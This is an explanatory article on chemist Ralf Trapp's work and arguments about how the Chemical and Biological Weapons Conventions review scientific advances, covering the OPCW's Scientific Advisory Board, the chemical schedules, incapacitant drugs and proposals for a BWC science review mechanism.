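# Ralf Trapp on reviewing science and technology for the chemical and biological weapons treaties

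## Ralf Trapp and the two treaties

Ralf Trapp is a chemist and toxicologist who advises governments and international bodies on chemical and biological arms control. Most of his work concerns two treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans weapons made from disease-causing organisms and from toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans weapons that harm through the toxicity of chemicals. Neither treaty expires, but the chemistry and biology behind the weapons keep changing. Trapp often writes about how a treaty can keep covering weapons that science makes possible after it was written. He argues that member states have to review scientific change regularly, work out what it means for the treaty, and then make decisions.

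### From toxicology to treaty work

Trapp was a laboratory scientist before he worked on arms control. He worked on chemical toxicology at the East German Academy of Sciences from 1978 to 1990, according to *Ralf Trapp*, a short biography from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) in the United States. At the academy's institute in Leipzig, he wrote a monograph for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) on how chemical warfare agents break down in nature and how armies and civilians can decontaminate what the agents have touched. He also advised the East German delegation to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where states were negotiating the CWC. The negotiations were still under way when Germany reunified in 1990, and Trapp went on to advise the united country's delegation.

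In 1993 he joined the secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that implements the CWC. His work there included industry inspections, verification policy and strategic planning. From 1998 to 2006 he was also secretary of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board (SAB), a panel of independent experts that advises the organisation's Director-General. Arms Control Law's *Dr Ralf Trapp Joins ACL* (2014) gives the same dates. The board first met in 1998, so Trapp served it from the beginning. The secretary is an OPCW official, not one of the board's experts, so the board's conclusions from those years are not his own opinions.

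Trapp left the OPCW in 2006 and has been an independent consultant since. His clients have included the OPCW, the United Nations, the European Commission and the Red Cross. He has contributed to studies of science advice for both treaties, some of them organised by the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry. He also published legal commentaries on the CWC with Walter Krutzsch around the time of its signing, and the two later produced a new one with the lawyer Eric Myjer.

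### A ban on purposes

Both treaties base their bans on a rule about purposes rather than a list of forbidden substances. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion.

The CWC sets out the rule in its Article II definitions. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on living processes, regardless of where it comes from or how it is made. Every such chemical, and every precursor used to make one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Article II permits four kinds of purpose: peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

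A waterworks that keeps chlorine, a toxic chemical, to purify drinking water does not have a chemical weapon, but an army that fills shells with it does. Under the quantity test, a defence laboratory can justify a small sample of nerve agent for testing gas masks, but not several tonnes. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* notes that the treaty does not define a "chemical weapons purpose". The treaty defines only the purposes it allows and bans all others, so the drafters did not need to foresee any particular substance.

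Article I of the BWC has a shorter version of the same rule. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The legal scholar Bertha (2023), in *Interconnectivity of CBW Regimes in Light of Advances of Science and Technology*, argues that the vagueness of this wording keeps the treaty from going out of date. But it also makes it harder to tell where legitimate work stops, because the BWC has no agreed lists of agents or amounts.

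The CWC has three schedules of toxic chemicals and precursors, which people often misread. According to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*, Schedule 1 is for chemicals with primarily military uses, while Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that could serve as weapons but also have considerable peaceful uses. In a 2008 article published by the Arms Control Association, *Advances in Science and Technology and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Trapp wrote that the schedules are neither a list of prohibited chemicals nor a definition of chemical weapons, and that "their sole purpose is to guide routine verification measures". A chemical's place on a schedule determines what a government must declare and what inspectors routinely look at, but whether the chemical is a weapon depends on Article II.

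A recent dispute concerns epibatidine, a poison that is on none of the schedules. It occurs in the skin of certain South American frogs, and chemists can now make it in the laboratory. Researchers once hoped to turn it into a painkiller, but it proved too toxic. In February 2026 five governments announced, in the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026), that their national laboratories had found epibatidine in samples from Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024. They accused Russia of breaking both treaties. Russia denied this and told the OPCW that epibatidine falls outside the CWC, according to the Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*.

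Whatever the truth about the death, Russia's legal argument is hard to reconcile with Article II. Epibatidine is a toxic chemical because it can kill by its chemical action on the nerves. The treaty would permit work on a painkiller but not the poisoning of a prisoner. Marc-Michael Blum, a former head of the OPCW's laboratory, likewise says in Meduza's *Why did Russia kill Navalny with a lethal frog toxin?* (2026) that any kind of toxic chemical can fall under the treaty. It is less clear whether an arms control treaty is the right tool for prosecuting a state-sponsored assassination, and experts disagree.

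The criterion may also have limits. Bertha discusses machines a few billionths of a metre across that could one day enter a cell and make it behave in a programmed way. Such a machine might cause harm without being a chemical or an organism in the ordinary sense. Bertha thinks the present wording could cover a machine used to do harm, partly because its effect on the body would still be chemical or biological. Bertha would nevertheless consider adding clarifying words to both treaties once the threat comes closer.

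### One treaty with inspectors, one without

The five governments alleged a breach of both treaties but took their complaint only to the OPCW. In the Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026), the international lawyer Barry de Vries explains that they did so because the CWC has mechanisms for dealing with an accusation and the BWC has almost none.

The difference shows in the length of the texts. Clapham and Hotchkiss (2025), two OPCW science officials writing in their own names, observe in *Preventing spread of chemical weapons in an era of rapid technological change* that the CWC runs to 167 pages and the BWC to fewer than four. Most of the extra length covers verification. OPCW inspectors make routine visits to check what members have declared about their chemical industries. They also oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared warfare agents,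 which took 26 years and ended in July 2023. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for a challenge inspection, and the OPCW can investigate an alleged attack. The CWC also requires the OPCW to have a scientific advisory board, a requirement found in no other disarmament treaty.

The BWC has 189 member states, nearly as many as the CWC's 193, but no comparable organisation. A small United Nations staff, the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), serves its meetings, and in 2022 the members agreed to add a fourth person. Members have also made a political commitment, which is not legally binding, to share information every year through what are known as confidence-building measures. A state that suspects a violation can ask for voluntary consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. Russia took allegations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine to the Council, which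 rejected them. De Vries doubts that the procedure can deal with violations, especially when the accused is one of the Council's five permanent members.

BWC members tried to close this gap. In 1991 they set up a group of experts to study which verification measures would be technically feasible. They later began negotiating a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty, that would have created an organisation and an inspection system like those of the CWC. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, with the tacit approval of Russia and China. Bertha describes the reasons for the rejection as both political and practical, and finds no substantial progress on verification until 2022, when members agreed to set up a working group to take up the question again.

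The two treaties therefore have very different means of reviewing and responding to new science. When scientists discover something that bears on chemical weapons, the chemical weapons treaty has a board to assess it, a secretariat to receive the board's advice and an inspectorate that can change its methods. Members of the biological weapons treaty have to create most of that first.

### Where chemistry and biology meet

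Toxins fall under both treaties, although the division of labour between the two assumed that chemical and biological weapons were different things. The BWC covers toxins because they come from living organisms, though they cannot multiply or spread from person to person as germs can. They are also poisonous chemicals, so they meet the CWC's definition of a toxic chemical. Both treaties apply regardless of how a toxin is made, so epibatidine made in a laboratory has the same legal status as epibatidine from a frog. Schedule 1 of the CWC lists two toxins by name, ricin from castor beans and saxitoxin from cyanobacteria.

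The two treaties used to overlap only narrowly, on toxins. Trapp argued in the 2008 Arms Control Association article that the overlap was growing, which he and others call convergence. Biologists had mapped the human genome and were learning how proteins work, so they had a much better idea of which molecules would act on which parts of the body. Chemists had automated the making and screening of compounds and could test vast numbers of new structures. Each group could use what the other had learned, and both were drawing on computing and engineering. The same advances that help a drug company find a medicine also make it easier and faster to find a poison.

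Peptide bioregulators, short chains of amino acids that the body uses to control its own functions, lie between toxins and ordinary drugs. In a July 2008 article on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Ralf Trapp* page, Trapp, Alan Pearson, Jonathan Tucker and Pal Aas warned that such substances could be used to incapacitate or kill. Bioregulators act like chemical agents, though knowledge of their effects comes from biology.

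A substance in the overlap will usually fall under at least one treaty and often under both, so convergence does not leave a gap in the ban, but verification is difficult. The CWC's inspectors work mainly from schedules that leave out most toxins, and the BWC has no inspectors. In 2008 Trapp doubted that the CWC could extend its verification to the overlap without meeting some of the same difficulties that had defeated the BWC protocol. He warned that a CWC review conference could fail by aiming too high, though he also thought it could not ignore the life sciences.

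### What does not adapt by itself

The general purpose criterion brings a new poison under the ban on the day someone first makes it, but inspections follow much later. According to the OPCW (2019), the first thing to consider in deciding whether a chemical belongs on Schedule 1 is whether anyone has already developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon, so the list tends to lag behind new weapons. The Novichok nerve agents, a Soviet family of perhaps a hundred related structures, were not on the schedules when one of them poisoned people in Salisbury, England, in 2018, as Arms Control Law's *Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention* recorded at the time. Using them as weapons was already illegal, but members did not add Novichok agents to Schedule 1 until late 2019. Facilities holding the newly listed chemicals had to make the initial declarations that SIPRI describes only after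 the change took effect in 2020, with inspections to follow.

Adding more chemicals to the schedules would not solve the problem. Trapp pointed out that many new biologically active compounds have legitimate uses, which the tight controls of Schedule 1 would severely hamper. Schedules 2 and 3 are looser, but their obligations apply only above fairly large quantities, so a potent new compound made in small batches would not be covered. He wrote that verification might "get stuck in the past" if the schedules stayed as they were and nothing else changed.

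National law has a similar weakness. Each member must pass legislation that binds its own companies and citizens, and Bertha finds that many have implemented the general purpose criterion poorly. Part of the reason is that a licensing office or customs officer can check a shipment against a list of names far more easily than they can judge how the buyer intends to use it. In a country whose law only copies the schedules, a private laboratory could make an unlisted poison without breaking domestic law, although the treaty bans it.

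Members also have to agree on what the treaties' words mean. The BWC's list of forbidden acts does not mention use, but nobody seriously argues that use is allowed, because states have long understood the ban to include it. The CWC's exception for law enforcement is less settled. Trapp reported in 2008 that some members read it as covering toxic chemicals other than riot control agents such as tear gas. He warned that, on that reading, a state could develop a new generation of incapacitating drugs and, if inspectors found them, claim the programme was for law enforcement. Advances in pharmacology make such drugs more feasible and the disagreement more dangerous.

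The drafters of both treaties anticipated some of this. They required members to hold Review Conferences, which take place about every five years, and to consider new scientific and technological developments at them. Shortly before the second CWC Review Conference, Trapp warned the treaty's members that they had to adapt how they implement the treaty or risk losing confidence in its effectiveness.

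## The chemical treaty's review cycle and Trapp's case for adapting to it

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board (SAB) helps prepare each Review Conference by reporting on new science. The Director-General comments on the report, and the member states decide how to respond. Sometimes they take no action. Trapp was the board's secretary during the first review, which ended with the 2003 Review Conference. By the second, in 2007 and 2008, he had left the OPCW and could argue in his own name for changing how it conducts inspections.

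### From scientists to member states

The board's legal basis is Article VIII of the CWC. Under paragraph 21(h), the Conference of the States Parties, the yearly meeting of all members, must review scientific developments that could affect the treaty and direct the Director-General to set up the board. Under paragraph 45, the Director-General organises the board, consulting the member states and then appointing people for their scientific expertise.

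France first proposed a scientific council in 1987, during the treaty negotiations, arguing that new science could undermine verification. According to *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC*, a history on the disarmament website The Trench, negotiators agreed by staying vague about how the Director-General and governments would divide responsibility for the resulting board. The disagreement returned as soon as they had to write detailed rules. A preparatory commission failed to settle the board's terms of reference in four years, and members approved them only in December 1997, after the treaty had taken effect. The budget paid for one meeting a year, and any extra meeting had to cost the OPCW nothing.

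The board now has 25 members from all regions of the world. When a subject needs closer study, the Director-General can ask for a temporary working group. Hotchkiss and Clapham explain in *Temporary working groups of the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board* that such a group often works for two years, combines board members with outside specialists and reports to the board. Groups since 2011 have covered the convergence of chemistry and biology, education, verification, investigative methods, toxin analysis, chemical forensics and, later, artificial intelligence.

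All of this feeds into the report for the Review Conference. For the 2018 conference, the board drew on 27 meetings and workshops and 453 presentations. Its leaders then briefed the working group of member states preparing the conference, using the slides in *Developments in Science and Technology* (Timperley, Tang and Forman, 2018). The Director-General sends members a separate assessment of the board's findings. None of this binds the members. Review Conferences try to agree on a final document by consensus, so a few determined delegations can keep a recommendation out of it.

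### The round of 2007 and 2008

The second round of review began in 2006, when the OPCW asked the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) to repeat its study for the first Review Conference. IUPAC's *Impact of Advances in Science and Technology on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2007) describes the resulting workshop, held in Zagreb in April 2007. The 68 participants came from 30 countries, and 17 of them worked for government departments, government laboratories or the national offices that implement the CWC. They heard talks on subjects such as drug development and the spread of the chemical industry, then split into small groups to work out what these changes could mean for the treaty.

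Trapp and three co-authors published the findings in *Impact of Scientific Developments on the Chemical Weapons Convention (IUPAC Technical Report)* (Balali-Mood, Steyn and colleagues, 2008). The SAB discussed the workshop at its next session and asked four of its members to draft the board's own report. That report, the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2008), came out on 28 February with the Director-General's comments attached. Trapp's article for the Arms Control Association appeared shortly before the conference opened on 7 April.

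The workshop report, the board and Trapp reached many of the same conclusions, but not independently, because Trapp had helped write the report and the board had used the workshop. The points where the board was less worried than Trapp are a better test of his argument than their agreement.

### Less time, fewer signs

Trapp's main concern in 2008 was that a state could get through the early stages of a weapons programme more quickly, while the means of detecting one had hardly improved. The discovery of toxic compounds had sped up, and newer manufacturing methods had made it quicker to move from the laboratory to the factory.

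He gave the example of microreactors, very small reaction vessels that chemical companies were starting to use because they are safe, efficient and cheap to install. A weapons maker could benefit in the same ways, and production in microreactors would show fewer outward signs than a traditional weapons plant. Across the industry, more plants could also switch products at short notice, and production was moving from Japan, the United States and western Europe to Asia, eastern Europe, Latin America and the Middle East. Some of the new host countries had little experience of regulating chemicals.

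The board saw the same trends but was less concerned about their pace. It reported that industry was adopting microreactors more slowly than some had predicted. It also noted that chemists had discovered many biologically active compounds in earlier decades, with relatively little effect on the development of new weapons. Turning a toxic compound into a weapon would still take "a major offensive programme".

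Trapp accepted much of this. An army still has to make an agent in bulk, store it, spread it and protect its own troops from it. He also thought terrorists would be more likely to use whatever toxic material they could get than to invent something new. He warned mainly about governments, which might use the new methods to get around the ban or break out of it quickly.

He gave the conference six issues to consider:

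1. whether the schedules needed amending;
2. how inspectors could use new equipment and methods;
3. whether new technology could help destroy chemical weapons, including old ones dumped at sea;
4. how to improve protection against chemical attack;
5. how to promote peaceful chemistry without weakening the ban;
6. what the blurring of chemistry and biology meant for the two treaties.

Some of these issues were practical and much easier than the first. For instance, the OPCW could not yet analyse blood and other samples from people exposed to chemicals, which made it harder to investigate an alleged attack. Trapp wanted that gap closed quickly.

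### Which plants to inspect

Trapp saw no good place on the schedules for the new biologically active compounds, because Schedule 1 was too strict for them and the other two were too loose. The board also opposed adding a large number of compounds, because that would mean more reporting and inspection. The Director-General agreed, but his summary of the advice left out the words "a large number", so it read as advice against any additions.

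One alternative was to inspect more plants that make chemicals not listed on the CWC's schedules. The treaty already has a category for these plants, called "other chemical production facilities". Negotiators created it to capture plants whose equipment might be able to make chemical weapons, whatever they currently produce. The category is broad enough to include both factories that can make only one basic product, such as a fertiliser, and multipurpose plants that can switch between many chemicals.

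Because of that breadth, more visits would not be enough. Trapp said the OPCW also needed more information about each plant, a better way to choose which plants to inspect, inspectors who could judge what a plant was capable of making, and the ability to take and analyse samples on site. The board supported the general direction and noted that the drafters had meant this part of the inspection system to change with production technology.

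Some developing countries objected to the proposal because they saw it as an attempt to control their use of chemical technology and to shift the burden of verification onto them. Whatever the motive, they had a point about the burden, because if the industry is moving to developing countries and inspectors follow it, those countries will receive more inspectors.

### Drugs for law enforcement

Trapp's other major worry was the CWC's disputed exception for law enforcement. He rejected the idea that an incapacitating drug could be a non-lethal weapon. Whether a toxic chemical kills depends on the dose, the health of the people exposed and where it is released. On a battlefield, an incapacitating drug could also make guns and artillery deadlier.

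A broad reading of the exception would also remove a safeguard. A state normally needs considerable time to turn a new agent into a usable weapon, and others may discover the work during that time. But discovering it achieves little if the state can defend the work as law enforcement.

The board saw advantages in making members declare every chemical they stockpile for law enforcement, including the types, quantities and delivery systems. Trapp thought this might be premature and asked only that members start discussing the problem. The Director-General added that developing ways to deliver such drugs could be hard to distinguish from a chemical weapons programme, and suggested that the conference could begin an evaluation.

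### What members did with the advice

The conference came close to failing. IDSA's *The Second CWC Review Conference*, a set of daily notes from an Indian research institute, reports that in the second week delegates borrowed heavily from the 2003 text to reach agreement, while parts of the draft grew weaker. Richard Guthrie's report from The Hague, *The Final Day (and a half)* (CBW Events, 2008), describes about twenty delegations negotiating in a side room while the rest waited for news. The conference adopted its final declaration just before six on Saturday morning, after its scheduled close.

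The declaration gave Trapp little of what he had asked for. Negotiators removed every reference to incapacitants from the section on general obligations. They asked the Director-General to study how to direct inspections towards more relevant plants and referred the board's report to a meeting of government experts. OPCW's *Call for Nominations for a Meeting of Governmental Experts* (2008) set aside three days for the meeting in February 2009, a year after the report came out. The independent scientists' advice therefore had to pass through a second panel, chosen by governments, on its way to the OPCW's Executive Council.

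Trapp had warned that a conference could fail by aiming too high, and the struggle over even this modest text suggests he had judged the politics well. But modest scientific aims do not protect a conference from disputes about other matters. The last dispute in 2008 was about whether to name a Security Council resolution on keeping weapons from terrorists. The Review Conferences of 2018 and 2023 both ended without an agreed final document, largely because of disputes over alleged chemical attacks.

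By the next round, people close to the process doubted that the advice was being used. Malcolm Dando, a specialist in biological and chemical arms control, wrote that it was not clear whether the IUPAC reports had influenced the Review Conferences (*Agent of change?*, 2012, an issue of a United Nations research journal published by UNIDIR). An independent panel advising the Director-General had also found deficiencies in how the OPCW requested and used scientific advice.

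Trapp wrote in the same issue that inspectors should check whether a company's declarations are accurate and also whether what they see at a plant is consistent with the treaty as a whole. He expected some members to resist, much as some states had resisted stronger nuclear inspections, but thought that without the change the inspections would slowly lose their value for security.

He also co-wrote *The Chemical Weapons Convention* for SIPRI that year (Daoudi, Hart and colleagues, 2012), which gives figures that show why it matters which plants inspectors choose. The OPCW's secretariat estimated that about 10 per cent of the plants making unlisted organic chemicals posed a relatively high risk. Inspectors had visited about a quarter of the plants in the "other" category, chosen largely at random, and many of those they visited could make only one type of product. Facilities handling Schedule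 1 chemicals were inspected frequently, although many posed only a small or moderate risk.

Daoudi and colleagues wrote that small adjustments to the selection method had been "all but exhausted". The remaining options were to exempt harmless plants, such as those making only methanol or urea, to require more detail in declarations, or to let the secretariat use information from other sources. All of these need the members' consent. The four authors did not expect the 2013 Review Conference to change direction, but hoped it would start a longer conversation. This aim was more modest than the programme Trapp had set out in 2008.

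The SAB's working group on convergence, which met from 2011 to 2013, dealt with a related gap. Members must declare plants that make certain unlisted chemicals "by synthesis". If that phrase covers only conventional chemistry, a factory that makes the same chemical with engineered microbes does not have to be declared. The board recommended counting any process designed to form a chemical as synthesis, and was still recommending this in OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2018). Daoudi and colleagues had raised a practical difficulty with this reading. If a company grows genetically modified plants as raw material for a chemical, it is unclear whether the field is part of the factory.

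The 2018 report also supports Trapp's point about thresholds. The board found that many facilities make potent drugs and medical toxins in amounts too small to declare, and it asked for the thresholds to be reviewed. It judged that biological processes offered no advantage for making traditional warfare agents, though they could be used to make toxins.

The board wrote in 2018 that technical discussion of incapacitants was "exhausted", because the scientific facts had not changed since it first considered the subject. The remaining choice was political. Members made part of it in 2021, when they adopted an understanding that spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system is not consistent with law enforcement under the CWC. This understanding came thirteen years after Trapp's article and covers only spraying, not all work on such drugs.

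The OPCW more readily adopted advice that it could carry out itself. The secretariat gained a science adviser and organised exercises to build up the ability to analyse samples from victims. By 2023 the board was discussing refinements to that work, such as storing blood as dried spots. Recommendations that would have changed what members must declare or whom inspectors may visit usually stalled.

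### The additions of 2019

In 2019 members amended the schedules for the first time, adding the Novichok nerve agents and some related chemicals to Schedule 1. There is some evidence that scientific review contributed. In its 2018 report the board proposed checking whether any chemicals should be added, removed or moved to a different schedule, because chemistry and the chemical industry had changed so much in 25 years. Ten years earlier it had mainly warned against long additions to the schedules. The Director-General also asked the board about new types of nerve agents, and it replied in July 2018.

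The timing suggests that the Salisbury poisoning prompted the additions. The attack took place in March 2018, before the board published its report or any government proposed them. Daoudi and colleagues noted in 2012 that the board had already considered how the Novichok agents related to the schedules but had been unable to comment fully. Vil Mirzayanov, a former Soviet military chemist, had described those agents. Member states had more than five years after that 2012 paper to ask for better information, but they did not change the list until someone had used one of the agents. The board's advice in July 2018 may have helped governments choose what to add, but it did not start the process.

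The CWC's backward-looking criteria for Schedule 1 encourage this order of events, and the episode supports Trapp's criticism of relying on the schedules. It also shows a limit of regular reviews, since the board could not assess agents properly when the governments that knew about them did not share the information.

That problem continued after the amendment. More than three years after the vote, the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023) warned of "significant information gaps" about the newly listed chemicals, for which inspectors were already responsible. It asked members for data on how to identify the chemicals, how toxic they are, whether existing protective equipment works against them and how to treat people exposed to them.

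## Proposals for a review mechanism in the biological treaty

The chemical treaty's members often ignored their scientific board's advice, but BWC members had no such board. Before 2011, they reviewed science mainly through background papers for each Review Conference. Some governments wrote papers on subjects they chose, the treaty's small support unit (ISU) compiled others on request, and scientific bodies sent in material. Delegates had to discuss all of it at the conference, alongside other treaty business.

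Trapp and John Hart, who ran SIPRI's work on chemical and biological weapons, examined these methods in *Science and Technology and their Impacts on the Biological and Toxin Weapons* (Hart and Trapp 2011), a report for the 2011 Review Conference. They found that many recent reviews only described the science. Reviewers showed how fast biology was changing but avoided asking how someone might misuse an advance, or how it affected the distinction between defensive and offensive research. The report was one of three texts on the problem that Trapp co-wrote in 2011 and 2012.

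### Beyond government control

Trapp wrote the earliest of the three, a November 2011 journal article, with the researcher Caitríona McLeish. They argued that biology had entered a "post-proliferation" period. Traditional non-proliferation relies on governments that control a dangerous technology and can refuse to pass it on. McLeish and Trapp thought too many people in too many countries could already do advanced biology for government control to be enough. They wanted scientists, companies and the public to share responsibility with governments, and called for a regular, "holistic" review of science involving all of these groups.

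There is good evidence that the capability to do biology has spread, though this does not show where people could make a weapon. Hart and Trapp cite an estimate that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $8.9 million in July 2007 to about $10,500 in July 2011. In *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a study for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli (2021) found that academic articles on biotechnology came from authors in 31 countries in 1990 and 113 in 2018.

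Hart and Trapp proposed keeping legal controls and adding self-regulation by scientists and industry, who are closer to the work. This was their answer to the objection that voluntary codes will not stop a government or group that has decided to make a weapon. They later accepted that, under this approach, governments lose some control over what people do and remain unsure of some other states' intentions.

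### Monitoring and assessment

Hart and Trapp's SIPRI report, paid for mainly by the Swedish foreign ministry, drew partly on a workshop with 17 researchers, scientists and officials. Its main distinction is between monitoring science to find new discoveries and assessing whether those discoveries change anything for the treaty.

Someone monitoring DNA sequencing would record its falling price, while someone assessing it would ask whether investigators could now tell a natural outbreak from a deliberate one, making an accusation of biological attack easier to check. Hart and Trapp thought such accusations had become easier to check. They also argued that scientific advances do not create new weapons options on their own, and that the setting matters more. For example, a secretive biodefence programme may alarm other countries even if its research is legitimate.

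They organised the report around four questions:

1. What is an "activity of concern" in the new scientific environment, and is the idea still useful when the same work can serve peaceful or hostile ends?
2. What is the right policy response to general trends, and to specific activities that may need regulation?
3. In what conditions will the treaty have to operate over the next 10 to 20 years?
4. Should the yearly meetings after 2011 take up science, and if so, how?

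They left the first question largely to the member states, although a reviewer who cannot say what would be worrying will struggle to assess anything. They answered the second with the mix of law and self-regulation. On the third, they declined to make predictions, which they said are generally wrong, and pointed to trends such as falling costs. They also wanted the yearly meetings to cover science.

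They did suggest six criteria for deciding whether a development is relevant. Only two are about new weapons: whether it might reveal a new agent, or explain a biological process in a way that could lead to one. The others are whether it might improve protection and treatment, help investigators, affect how open countries are about their research, or create chances for cooperation.

Hart and Trapp wanted members to agree on how to review science before they discussed particular advances. Otherwise, they warned, a review could cover "everything and nothing". They said members should first settle the review's purpose and how they would judge its success.

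The weakness of this approach is that governments can discuss method indefinitely. Hart and Trapp noticed a similar problem elsewhere in the treaty, where members found it easier to discuss each other's laws than to ask about particular biodefence projects. Members have since spent much of fifteen years discussing the design of a review body without creating one.

### A form for sharing national reviews

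Some governments already review the life sciences for their own defence planning. One of Hart and Trapp's proposals was to add a form to the yearly confidence-building measures so that governments could tell each other how they do this, which would not require a new body. The table shows their template filled in with an invented example, a country's review of portable tests for cattle disease.

| Entry in the template | Invented example |
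|---|---|
| Principles and objectives | Find out whether cheaper tests affect how the country implements the BWC |
| Areas of science | Hand-held tests that identify common cattle diseases on the farm |
| Methodology | A two-day workshop of vets, manufacturers and health officials, with two outside experts checking the report |
| Main sources | Published trials and patents |
| Impact on implementing the BWC | Vets can confirm a natural outbreak within a day, so a false suspicion of attack is less likely to last |
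| Measures proposed | Train rural vets and offer training to other member states |
| Published documents | The workshop report |
| Criteria useful for other reviews | Does the test work without a laboratory? Does it give a reliable answer sooner? |

Another government could disagree with the conclusion but still see how the reviewers reached it. Hart and Trapp wanted the form to focus on method rather than list everything a country had examined. That makes sense politically, since a defence ministry may be willing to explain how it assesses threats but not which ones worry it most.

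The form would help only if countries carried out reviews and reported them, and few have contributed much on science so far. *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Forman, Stevance and Popovici, 2025), a paper for the International Science Council, reports that twelve member states submitted working papers on scientific topics or science advice between the 2016 and 2022 Review Conferences. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also submitted papers as a bloc.

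### On the agenda but without a decision

The December 2011 Review Conference put science on the agenda of the yearly meetings for 2012 to 2015. In 2012, after the first meeting of experts that July, Hart and Trapp assessed the new arrangement in *Science, Technology, and the Biological Weapons Convention*. They noted that members would consider science systematically for the first time since the verification experts' study of 1992 and 1993.

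But at the yearly meetings members could only "discuss, and promote common understanding and effective action", and any collective decision had to wait for the next Review Conference in 2016. Hart and Trapp estimated that the time from an innovation to its general use had shrunk from perhaps a century to a decade or less. They expected the gap between science and diplomacy to grow.

Critics of the meetings were probably right. Revill and colleagues report that the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, said in 2016 that treaty members had fixed the topics five years ahead, that non-specialists contributed too much, and that members' specific questions went unanswered.

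Hart and Trapp saw from a dispute over bird flu research how hard the decisions could be. Scientists had modified a bird flu virus so that it spread more easily between laboratory animals, and others argued over whether journals should publish the two papers on the work in full. Most members of a World Health Organization committee opposed censorship, and both papers appeared in full in 2012.

Hart and Trapp asked whether anyone can judge such research on its peaceful merits alone and when someone should raise the security risks, but they did not say whether publication was right. By the time a paper reaches a journal, the work is finished and the only choice left is whether to publish it. Hart and Trapp wanted scientists and security officials to talk regularly and so spot problems earlier. These talks could have taken place at BWC meetings, but the meetings had no authority to settle a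 case.

### The link to peaceful cooperation

Hart and Trapp also linked the review of science to Article X of the BWC, which gives members the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Non-aligned countries often complain that export controls deny them this right. Exporting countries reply that they must be able to refuse a sale that might help a weapons programme.

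A review that looked only for dangers would give the exporters more reasons to refuse. Hart and Trapp wanted reviewers to look for opportunities as well, such as a new technique that several countries could develop together. They also suggested studying the treaty's new database of requests for and offers of help to see what cooperation was taking place and what was blocking it.

The link between scientific review and international cooperation has proved politically important. In UNIDIR's survey, 16 of 17 non-aligned respondents thought it important or essential for a review body to cover international cooperation, but only 7 of 16 in the Western group agreed. One argument against creating a review body was that members should first set up a body for Article X. A review therefore needs to offer something on cooperation to win wide support, but disputes over trade or aid can then delay the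 scientific work.

### Forty years of proposals

Governments had been proposing better reviews for decades. Argentina suggested periodic evaluation in 1980, the Soviet Union and two allies proposed a group of scientific experts in 1986, and the European Union called for an advisory panel in 2001. None of these proposals led to a standing body.

In 2016 Russia proposed a committee of 20 scientists, appointed by the treaty's three regional groups. It would look for advances that could help a weapons maker, benefit the treaty or help countries manage biological risks. The United States, the United Kingdom and a group of Nordic countries preferred a process open to experts from every member state. The president of that year's Review Conference included an open process in a draft decision, but members did not agree to create one. In 2017 they settled for a yearly meeting of experts on science.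 In 2019 Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden revived the idea of a small body, this time with 21 members.

UNIDIR's survey showed that governments disagreed mostly about how to design a review mechanism. Of the 42 that replied, 39 called a mechanism important or essential. Twenty-three wanted a limited number of participants, and 12 wanted some form of open participation. Fewer than a quarter of the treaty's members replied, so the survey is only a rough guide to what the rest thought.

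The 2022 Review Conference then created a working group to strengthen the treaty and asked it to recommend how to set up two new mechanisms, one to review science and one to promote cooperation under Article X. The working group's proposal for science combines the two older designs. A large Review Group would be open to an expert from every member state, and a Reporting Committee of up to 25 of those experts would turn the group's material into advice. Temporary working groups could bring in other specialists. In 2024, participants at a meeting in Trieste tried out an advisory body.

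### Small, open or both

The table compares the three designs, drawing mainly on Revill and colleagues and Forman and colleagues.

| | Small expert board | Body open to all members | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Experts can serve as individuals, but some may stay close to their governments | Governments send whom they like, so debate may become political | Experts serve as individuals, but governments nominate them |
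| Regional balance | Depends on quotas or rotation | Every country can take part if it can afford to | Every country can join the large group, but the committee still needs a balance |
| Cost | Usually lowest | Potentially high, depending on who pays for experts to attend | Two bodies to support, from members' dues and voluntary gifts |
| Route to decisions | Short, consistent advice, but no Director-General to receive it | Governments hear the debate directly, but changing attendance makes advice hard to write | The committee drafts advice for all members, who must still decide what to do with it |

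Critics of a small board say that 20 or 25 people cannot cover all of the life sciences. The OPCW's board, the usual model, deals with this by inviting speakers and setting up temporary groups. Governments that see participation as a right raise a harder objection. One told UNIDIR that all members are entitled to join any discussion under the treaty. Rotating seats among regions would help, but most countries would still have no expert on the board at any given time.

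A small board would also need someone to assign it questions and respond to its reports. At the OPCW, the Director-General does both. Forman and colleagues suggest that a senior UN disarmament official could respond to a BWC board's reports. The official could explain why the advice matters but would have no power to act on it.

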